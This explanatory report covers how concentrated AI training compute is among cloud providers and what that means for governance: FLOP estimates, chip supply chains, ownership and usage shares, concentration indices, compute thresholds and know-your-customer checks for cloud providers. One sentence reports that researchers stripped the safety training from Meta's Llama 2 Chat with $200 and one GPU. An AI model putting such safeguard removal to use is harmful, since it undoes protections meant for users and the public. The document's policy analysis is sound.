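# Concentration of AI training compute among cloud providers: what it means for governance

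## What training compute is and why regulators look to it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, counted in arithmetic operations or in chips. The most capable models need so much of it that developers train them in large data centres full of specialised chips. A few companies, most of them American, own most of these chips. Some developers belong to companies that own their hardware. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent capacity from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware.

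Governments look to compute because it is hard to hide and impossible to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier for a regulator to find, count and withhold than anything else that goes into an advanced model. Later work on the subject keeps returning to this argument. Whether it is right depends on how training works and on who makes, owns and rents out the chips.

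### Training, inference and the size of a run

A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means feeding the network vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch so that its outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but models produce a great many answers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research.

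Even the research half goes mostly to work other than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but people often count only the final run as the compute behind a model, and on these figures that leaves out most of the research spending.

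The unit for all this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP is a total and FLOP per second is a speed, and the two are easy to confuse. They connect like this:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip commonly used for comparison, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, but a developer might get 30% of that in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, one H100 would need more than 50,000 years to complete the run, while 100,000 of them would need a little over six months. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes only about a third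 of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. Much of the rest came from using more and faster chips at once.

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own. To total chips of different kinds, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100.

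A cluster is a group of chips working as a single system. During training, each chip handles a slice of the data or of the neural network, and the chips must combine their results before the next step can start. This repeats for weeks, and if the connections between chips are slow, the chips sit idle. Developers have therefore put them in one building or campus, with internal links far faster than an ordinary internet connection, though newer methods that need less communication are loosening that constraint. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run. That gap explains why people who want to restrain AI would much rather act before a model exists than after.

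### One run, from chip design to model

Stargate Abilene, a data-centre campus in Texas, shows who stands between a design and a trained model.

Nvidia designed the chips and can refuse to sell them, and the US government can forbid their sale. Once a chip is sold, Nvidia has little control over what the buyer does with it. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would stop working when a licence lapsed, but they call such mechanisms highly speculative.

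The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering puts TSMC's share of logic chips for AI data centres at essentially 100%. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC also controls nearly all of the advanced packaging that joins processor to memory, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four biggest AI chip designers used more than 90% of that packaging and memory but only about 12% of advanced logic production. So a regulator who wanted to count new AI chips would learn more from the packaging lines than from the wafer plants, which mostly make chips for phones and other products. Any of these manufacturers could cut off future chips, but none could switch off a chip already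 in a data centre.

The next stage is the building. The infrastructure company Crusoe started work at Abilene in June 2024 and raised $11.6 billion with partners to expand the site to eight buildings, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's Stargate DC in Texas*. Crusoe (2025) reported that Oracle began delivering Nvidia racks a year after work began, and that the campus was running early training jobs by the end of September 2025. A company in Crusoe's position can decline to build or can cut the power. Energy suppliers can also hold up a site, though less deliberately. Trouble with gas supplies could delay Project Jupiter, another Oracle and OpenAI site in New Mexico, by a year or two, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026).

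Oracle, the cloud provider, owns the chips at Abilene. They amount to just over a million H100-equivalents, draw 824 megawatts, and cost about $31 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. Oracle can shut a customer out in the middle of a training run, by disconnecting the network if necessary. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider can probably tell from its ordinary billing and usage data how much compute a customer has used and whether the job looks like large-scale training. The same data would not show what the customer trained the model on or which safety tests it ran.

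OpenAI, the developer, can stop its own run at any time, and it alone knows what the run is for.

Anyone who can restrict the chip supply has to do so months or years before a training run. Only the data center operator and the AI developer can halt a run in progress. Google is both, since Google DeepMind trains on Google's own machines, so no outside firm can stop its runs. To address this, Heim and colleagues wanted a compute provider's duties to cover its internal use too. The companies involved also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* records that an extension of the Abilene data center planned for OpenAI and Oracle went to Microsoft instead.

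### Four properties, and what each depends on

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other ingredients of AI. They rate compute "high" on four properties and rate none of the other three "high" on any of them.

Compute is detectable, meaning that outsiders can find large concentrations of it. Big sites need land, permits, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI estimates their capacity from satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Its estimates include a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). But finding a large data centre does not establish that it trains AI, because most house ordinary servers and aerial photographs do not show what the machines are computing. Compute stays detectable only if powerful models continue to need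 big sites and nobody can hide enough chips for a large run. Barnett points out that even if the vast majority of chips stay easy to track, the untracked remainder grows in absolute terms, and the absolute number determines whether someone could train a dangerous model out of sight.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same chip's time at once. Software is much harder to restrict. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and the weights of today's top openly released models come to about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Chips remain excludable as long as regulators can reach the people who hold them. Smuggling weakens this control, and so does a state that stockpiles chips and declines to cooperate. Control also depends on which hardware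 can be used to train AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the types of compute suitable for AI development could change, and Sastry and colleagues concede that nothing fundamental rules out training on large numbers of linked gaming GPUs, which consumers own by the million.

Compute is also quantifiable, meaning that it is easy to measure. Anyone can count chips and look up their peak speed. The share of that speed achieved in training is less certain. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase, so a regulator who knew the chips and the dates could still be off by a factor of two. That error is tolerable when the limits differ by factors of ten. Without records of the chips and dates, estimates are much rougher, and Epoch AI has sometimes had to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Measuring compute accurately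 therefore depends on honest reporting by developers or the firms that rent chips to them.

Regulating by training compute also depends on a given amount of compute continuing to indicate the same level of ability, and this is its weakest assumption. In the estimates Barnett collects, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by between 3 and 60 times a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of those rates and in about seven months at the fastest.

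The last property is a concentrated supply chain, made up of a handful of firms from ASML to Nvidia. It stays concentrated only until someone builds a second chain, and Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to a country gives it a reason to do so. China has made a start, and the Huawei site runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Ownership is concentrated too, with five companies holding about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A register of new chips relies on concentrated manufacturing, while a duty on cloud providers to vet their customers relies on concentrated ownership. Either kind of concentration could decline without the other.

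Sastry and colleagues argue that although algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to match existing capabilities, the most capable models will still come from the few actors with the most compute, and regulators can still reach those actors. This argument holds if the danger comes from models at the frontier, but not if some fixed level of ability is dangerous, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling. Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible at some point if that trend continued. Each argument may hold for different harms. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that some risks never required much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, and one group of researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single GPU.

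### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute or chip capacity above which a legal duty applies. Thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, whereas nobody can test a model before it exists. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute is only a high-level proxy for what a model can do.

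Some compute thresholds apply to the total FLOP used in a training run, and others apply to the speed of a cluster. Crossing a threshold may be banned, or it may trigger a licence requirement or monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include numerical thresholds. The strictest of the four would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the two loosest would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP. A run the size of Grok 4's would be illegal under two of the four and subject to a licence or monitoring under the others. Two proposals also cap cluster speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. The Abilene cluster already exceeds the higher cap by a factor of about ten.

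Most existing rules also treat capability as something that builds up during one long, expensive, geographically concentrated computation, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that they typically make no assumptions about inference. But developers can now get better results from a finished model by letting it run longer on each problem, and a count of training FLOP doesn't capture those gains.

### Three further terms

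In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. A shortage of compute might slow this process because experiments need chips, but Barnett fears that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone.

Sovereign compute is compute that a state can direct or rely on without the consent of another state or a foreign company. Politicians often use the phrase more loosely, sometimes for any capacity located in the country.

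Embodied AI senses and acts through a machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. Some of its computing happens on chips inside the machine rather than in a cloud provider's data centers. Sastry and colleagues did not expect any single actor to control most of the inference chips in devices.

### Questions for an analyst

Whether a rule can rely on concentrated compute depends on the answers to ten questions, and the later ones are hard to answer without the earlier ones.

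1. How much AI compute do the largest owners hold, and does the picture change when one counts users instead?
2. Can cloud providers tell who is training a large model, and what can they do about it?
3. How far does compute limit recursive self-improvement?
4. If only a few companies can automate AI research at scale, who oversees them?
5. Which forms of remote access to chips do US export rules cover?
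6. When a country builds its own compute, whose consent does it still need?
7. How much training could leave the large clouds?
8. Where do robots and vehicles run their AI, and which governments can reach them?
9. Is easier oversight worth the market power that comes with it?
10. Which rules can safely rest on concentrated compute, and which need some other footing?

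## Measuring how concentrated AI compute is

Concentration of AI compute can be measured by who owns it, who uses it or where it is located. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while the five largest AI developers used perhaps 38% of the compute then running. The United States received 72% of the AI compute that has reached data centres since 2022. All three figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates. Which one matters depends on the rule, because a duty to vet customers falls on owners, a duty to test models falls on the developers who use the chips, and a government can send inspectors only to buildings on its own territory.

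### Who owns the chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how much computing power Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides the total among owners. It assigns all of Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips make up most of the total and are much harder to divide, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells through server manufacturers.

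For those chips Epoch AI begins with Nvidia's own statements that its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' estimates help to split that revenue by company. The result for most of 2025 is about 21% for Microsoft, 13% for Meta, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle. These companies also pay 5–10% less per server than smaller clouds do, so their dollars buy more chips. If large buyers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then compared with the average price, each dollar buys them more chips by a factor of

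(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With *h* at one half, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, and Epoch AI raises its chip counts accordingly. It also checks the shares for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending, which is informative because both rely mainly on Nvidia. The check is of little use for Amazon, which spends much of its capital on warehouses.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest data-centre owners, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds far more than the others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its total at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's AI compute, with TPUs accounting for almost 4 million of that.

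Lower figures for the same five companies are consistent with the 71%. The companies own around 60% of the computing power of *Nvidia* chips, a figure that excludes TPUs and Trainium. "Over two-thirds" comes from the headline of the Epoch AI article that reports the 71%, as listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page.

The 71% total for the five is more reliable than the split between them, because Nvidia's disclosures limit the total directly. Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, and Epoch AI had to extrapolate from them. For Oracle, it had only one firm's estimate for 2024 and Oracle's capital spending. Counting known clusters would avoid this guesswork but miss most of the chips, because the more than 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of existing capacity.

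Ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI attributes the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis to xAI, a developer now part of SpaceX, although outside investors own part of the site.

The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is a tenth of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Broadcom plans to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, so this compute should not all be added to Google's share. If Anthropic buys TPUs it would otherwise have rented from Google, ownership becomes less concentrated while the number of chips Anthropic uses stays the same.

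### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so a count of owners largely misses them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) instead estimated how much compute developers use. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20–30% of the AI compute then running. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the frontier divisions of Google and Meta, might account for another 15%. On these estimates, the five largest developers used less than half of the world's AI compute.

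In September, Epoch AI replaced these rough figures with estimates that have proper error ranges. The last column below divides each median by 16 million H100-equivalents, the May article's main estimate of how much compute was running.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, Dec 2025 (median) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% |
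| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

The figure of 16 million H100-equivalents is uncertain because it depends on how long chips take to be installed and connected to power after they are sold. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months. If that was typical, the chips running in December were those sold by the end of September, which gives 16 million. A six-month lag would give about 12 million, and the five developers would then be using 51% of the total rather than less than half. CoreWeave had cut its delay to weeks by late 2025, which supports a larger total. But Nvidia often books a sale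 when it delivers to a server assembler, some time before the chip reaches a data centre, which supports a smaller one.

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable in the table, because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less reliable. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommender systems. Outside estimates from mid-2025 divided Meta's chips about evenly between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, but Meta has since turned sharply towards frontier AI.

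OpenAI's figure excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them might raise the figure by a quarter. The estimates cover only American developers, so they don't show China's position.

Use of AI compute is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, with Anthropic's rising from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's use more than quadrupled. If two developers that together had 20% of the world's compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five, according to Epoch AI's May article. This illustrates compounding and shouldn't be taken as a forecast, since the same article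 says the growth probably can't continue without an economic transformation.

### Who rents from whom

Rental deals can quickly change who uses compute without changing who owns it. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The price was up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic had been using in December and about half of what xAI had. The owner hasn't changed, and Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the site's owner and Anthropic as its user.

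A company that trains its own frontier models now also provides cloud computing to one of its rivals. A rule written in 2025 that listed the big cloud providers would probably have left that company out.

The other deals overlap. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has added Google and Amazon. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google before it signed with CoreWeave and SpaceX. Google owns the most compute but also rents from SpaceX, while Meta rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from specialist AI clouds and resells it to its own customers. In such cases, the owner of the machines may not know who the reseller's customers are. A law that puts a duty on "the provider" therefore has to specify whether it means the owner or the reseller.

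### Where the chips stand

Epoch AI used customs records to locate AI chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so trade data can show where they go next. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

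Chinese companies hold only a little over 5% of AI compute in the ownership data, about half China's share by location. Smuggling probably explains most of the difference, because the ownership figure excludes chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate for those chips through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the 20 million sold worldwide. The two datasets also cover different periods, so they wouldn't match exactly even without smuggling.

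American companies, by contrast, own a larger share of the world's AI compute than the United States hosts. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together owned about 78% at the end of 2025, and smaller American clouds owned additional compute. The total is at least six percentage points above the share located in the United States, as expected given that the hyperscalers commonly build abroad. American law can therefore reach somewhat more compute through companies than through territory.

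Customs records are also an imperfect measure of AI compute. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling, but it also means that two governments' records of the same trade can differ sixfold. Customs records also cover only hardware, so when a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre abroad, that compute counts towards the country where the data centre is located.

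### A concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration as a single number. Competition authorities calculate it by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, while a market split equally among a hundred companies scores 100. Squaring the shares gives extra weight to larger companies.

The calculation for AI compute needs each owner's share. Epoch AI's figures give about 25% for Google, 11.5% for Meta (2.3 million H100-equivalents), 4.3% for CoreWeave (852,000) and 2.8% for xAI (550,000). The five hyperscalers together hold 71%, which leaves 34.5% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined. The split below among those three is an estimate based on their shares of Nvidia's revenue, with an allowance for Amazon's Trainium chips.

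| Owner | Share of AI compute, end of 2025 (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 17 | 289 |
| Amazon | 12 | 144 |
| Meta | 11.5 | 132 |
| Oracle | 5.5 | 30 |
| CoreWeave | 4.3 | 18 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 8 |
| These seven | 78.1 | 1,246 |

The index by company is therefore roughly 1,250. It doesn't depend much on the reconstructed split between Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. An even split would give about 1,180, and a split of 20%, 10% and 4.5% would give about 1,300. The owners missing from the table hold 22% between them. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner. If so, none of the missing owners has more than 4.3%, and together they can add at most 94 points to the index.

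When the index is calculated by country, the United States' 72% share contributes 72² = 5,184 and China's 10% share contributes 100, for a total of 5,284 before other countries are counted. If the remaining 18% were all in one country, the index would be 5,608.

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. For AI compute, the index is well below that when measured by company ownership, but nearly three times the threshold when measured by country. It is lowest when measured by user. The five developers in the earlier table contribute only about 325 points, and if no other user is bigger than OpenAI, the total can't exceed about 1,000.

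The guidelines are only a loose comparison, because they are about mergers between competitors in a market and much of this compute isn't for sale. Meta has no cloud business, and Google keeps about half of its machine-learning compute for itself. Countries don't merge either, so the index by country is only a convenient summary. For designing a rule, it is more useful to know how many companies the rule has to bind. Binding five companies would cover 71% of AI compute and binding seven would cover 78%, but the remaining 22% may involve dozens of small clouds and many Chinese buyers.

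### How much of the world's compute a record run needs

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest training compute in Epoch AI's database of models, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. That is nearly twice the figure for Grok 4. An H100 has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. If a developer achieves 40% of that peak for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the number of chips required is

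9.4 × 10^26 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 275,000 H100s

This is about 1.7% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. The share was probably nearer 1% by the time OpenAI trained the model, because the global stock had kept growing.

This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Forty per cent utilisation is optimistic compared with the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume, and at 35% the run needs 314,000 chips. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's peak speed and could halve the number of chips needed. The FLOP figure is the biggest source of uncertainty. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, even estimates labelled "confident" may be off by a factor of three either way, and "speculative" ones by a factor of 31. An error of a factor of three either way would put the requirement anywhere between about 92,000 and 825,000 H100s.

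OpenAI's own statements provide a check. The company said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were Nvidia Blackwells, and Epoch AI counts 100,000 of them as about 250,000 H100s. Running at 40% of peak performance, they would finish the run in 110 days. The match is close but may be partly circular, because Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from the size of the data centre.

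A record run takes a small share of the world's compute. Every owner in the table above has more than 275,000 H100-equivalents in total, though not necessarily in one place. Many more owners have enough compute for smaller runs. At the same 40% utilization over 100 days, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s and a run of 10^25 takes about 2,900. CoreWeave already had some 44,000 H100s at the end of 2023. Tesla, which few people would call a compute provider, reported the equivalent of 120,000 in September 2025, enough for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days if it could use them all together. Regulators would therefore have perhaps a dozen owners to watch under a rule aimed at record runs, and far more under a rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, whatever the hyperscalers' combined share.

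### Common errors

Shares of the general cloud market are a poor proxy for shares of AI compute, though people often use them because they are easy to find. These figures include revenue from storage, databases and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. They leave out Meta, which owns more than a tenth of the world's AI compute. Google usually ranks third by cloud revenue, behind Amazon and Microsoft, but owns more AI compute than anyone else.

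Counting chips misleads too, because chips differ so much in speed. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute, since it depends more on weaker chips. Converting to H100-equivalents corrects for this, but the conversion uses each chip's specified peak 8-bit speed, and real speed also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI warns that Huawei's rated speeds may not match real performance. The gap between peak speed and useful work is large when chips run AI agents. On an index that accounts for memory and communication, the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by peak speed grew 2.6-fold.

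Confusing units can cause enormous errors in compute estimates. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* has the right number in its headline, but its text describes Astra's hardware as more than 100,000 server *racks*. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so the text implies at least 7.2 million Blackwells, or 18 million H100-equivalents, which is nearly all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

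Growth rates are also easy to confuse, because some describe total capacity and others describe new capacity. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI also reports a doubling time of nine months for the capacity added each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a sixfold surge in 2023. If additions keep growing at 2.5-fold, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate. The capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend and the 2.5-fold growth in additions both continued, the largest site would hold a growing share of the world's compute.

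Treating all AI capacity as training capacity is the error that matters most for regulation. The five developers have 38% of running compute. If they all devoted half of it to research, as OpenAI did in 2025, and 10–23% of that half to final training runs, as in Denain and Wu's small sample, final runs would use only 2–4% of the world's AI compute over a year. Even if the true share were twice that, a cloud provider looking for a large training run would have to distinguish it from inference, experiments, recommender systems and thousands of ordinary customers' jobs.

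## Using cloud providers to check who trains large models

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks do in financial regulation. Governments require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments because banks already see the transactions. Developers would still have to obey the rules on training, and cloud providers' records would help regulators check compliance.

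### What a provider can see and do

Heim and colleagues give providers the roles of securing facilities, keeping records, verifying customers and their workloads, and enforcing rules. To judge what is feasible, they drew on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

Security matters because a thief who copies a model's weights escapes most of the other controls. The provider guards the building, patches the firmware, runs the firewalls and isolates customers' machines from one another. The customer is responsible for securing its own staff, passwords and software, and the provider can see little of how well it does this. Heim and colleagues think a careful customer of a careful provider is safe from most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from hackers backed by a state. They suggest tougher legal standards for any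 provider able to host a frontier training run.

Providers already do most of what record keeping requires. For billing, they store the customer's name, payment details and login addresses, along with the type of chip and the hours rented. To maintain their clusters, they also log power draw and the traffic between machines, and some log how busy each chip is. A customer can fake much of the identity data but can hardly alter the record of how many chips they rented and for how long. Providers do not normally keep or inspect the customer's code, training data or settings. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping "highly feasible". The records would mainly help governments see how much compute different sectors use and help investigators trace a harmful model to the people who trained it.

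Verification is harder, because the provider has to draw conclusions from the data. Checking identity is probably feasible if providers concentrate on the few customers who rent at frontier scale. If a rich customer is determined to hide its owners, providers might need the methods banks use on risky clients, such as commissioning an intelligence report.

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a customer is running. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. They suggested that a provider list which of its hardware could train a frontier model, then collect examples of different jobs on that hardware and use them to build a classifier. Customers would declare what they were running, and the provider would investigate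 if the classifier's result didn't match. They judged this likely to be feasible for large-scale training and inference, but the patterns change as methods change. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many answers and learns from their grades, so the job looks partly like inference.

Compute accounting estimates how much computation a customer has used. The simplest method bases the estimate on the chips and hours rented and an assumed utilisation rate. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That looks too high. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, the same assumptions give about 38,000 chips, and a customer with 100% utilisation would need only 13,000. A provider deciding whom to watch should start from the lowest figure, and should halve it for customers who can train with 8-bit numbers. More exact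 methods read the counters built into the chips or measure memory traffic and power. All these methods cover everything the customer ran, so they give only an upper limit on the size of any single training run.

To confirm the training data or the safety tests, a provider would still need to read the customer's code or data. "Confidential computing" may eventually remove that need. It uses a sealed area of a chip to prove one fact about a job while keeping the rest secret, but nobody had fully validated it for this purpose when Heim and colleagues wrote their paper.

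Providers can easily enforce rules against a whole account, since they already suspend customers who break their terms. They can also slow a job or reduce the number of chips it uses while they ask questions. They cannot currently block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. The larger gap is legal, because somebody has to decide when a provider must cut off a developer, who gives the order and how the developer can appeal.

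### The know-your-customer scheme, step by step

In a know-your-customer check, a cloud provider establishes who a customer is and who owns it before renting out compute. Egan and Heim (2023) adapt these checks from banking to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*.

1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP and reviews it regularly with industry. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the compute used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.
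2. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into FLOP, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects its registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners. Under the US financial rule that Egan and Heim borrow, a beneficial owner is anyone who has substantial control of a company or at least 25% of it. The provider checks the answers against government registers, and asks what the compute is for and whether anyone else will use it.
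4. The provider compares the customer with a "high-risk" profile written by the government and reports any match. Warning signs include a place on the Entity List (the US list of restricted foreign organisations), unexplained funding, and an order far larger than current leading models need.
5. The provider refuses anyone the law bars, and cuts off any customer who reaches the threshold without passing the identity check.
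6. The provider keeps a record of whom it served and refused. It also watches for changes, such as signs of training from a customer who said it would only run finished models.

A match with the high-risk profile leads to a report but not, by itself, to refusal. Egan and Heim wanted the government to require companies on the Entity List to get a licence for large amounts of compute, but opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. A provider can withdraw rented compute at any time, whereas the United States can't recall exported chips.

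The warnings at 50% and 80% would help with a customer whose use grew slowly, but not with a record-size training run. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra over 100 days, the run passed 10^26 FLOP on the eleventh day, and the 80% warning would have come only two days earlier. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the run would have triggered both warnings and passed the threshold within about a day. Egan and Heim have a good answer to this, which is that customers plan rentals of thousands of chips in advance. Orders of that size involve sales teams and reservations, so the provider can do the check before it signs the contract.

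A bigger weakness is that the scheme counts a customer's total use. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model may take two to four times as much compute as the training itself. Denain and Wu's figures suggest roughly four to ten times, for a whole company over a year. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to fall far below or far above the threshold, which was reasonable in 2023. Now a company that used 29,000 H100s for 100 days to answer users' questions would pass 10^26 FLOP without training anything. An identity check on such a company would do little harm, but the provider would need workload classification to know whether there was a training run to report.

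Banking history also suggests that the scheme would need real penalties. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but customers became more evasive.

### What became law

In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety-test results. Owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Biden also directed the Department of Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

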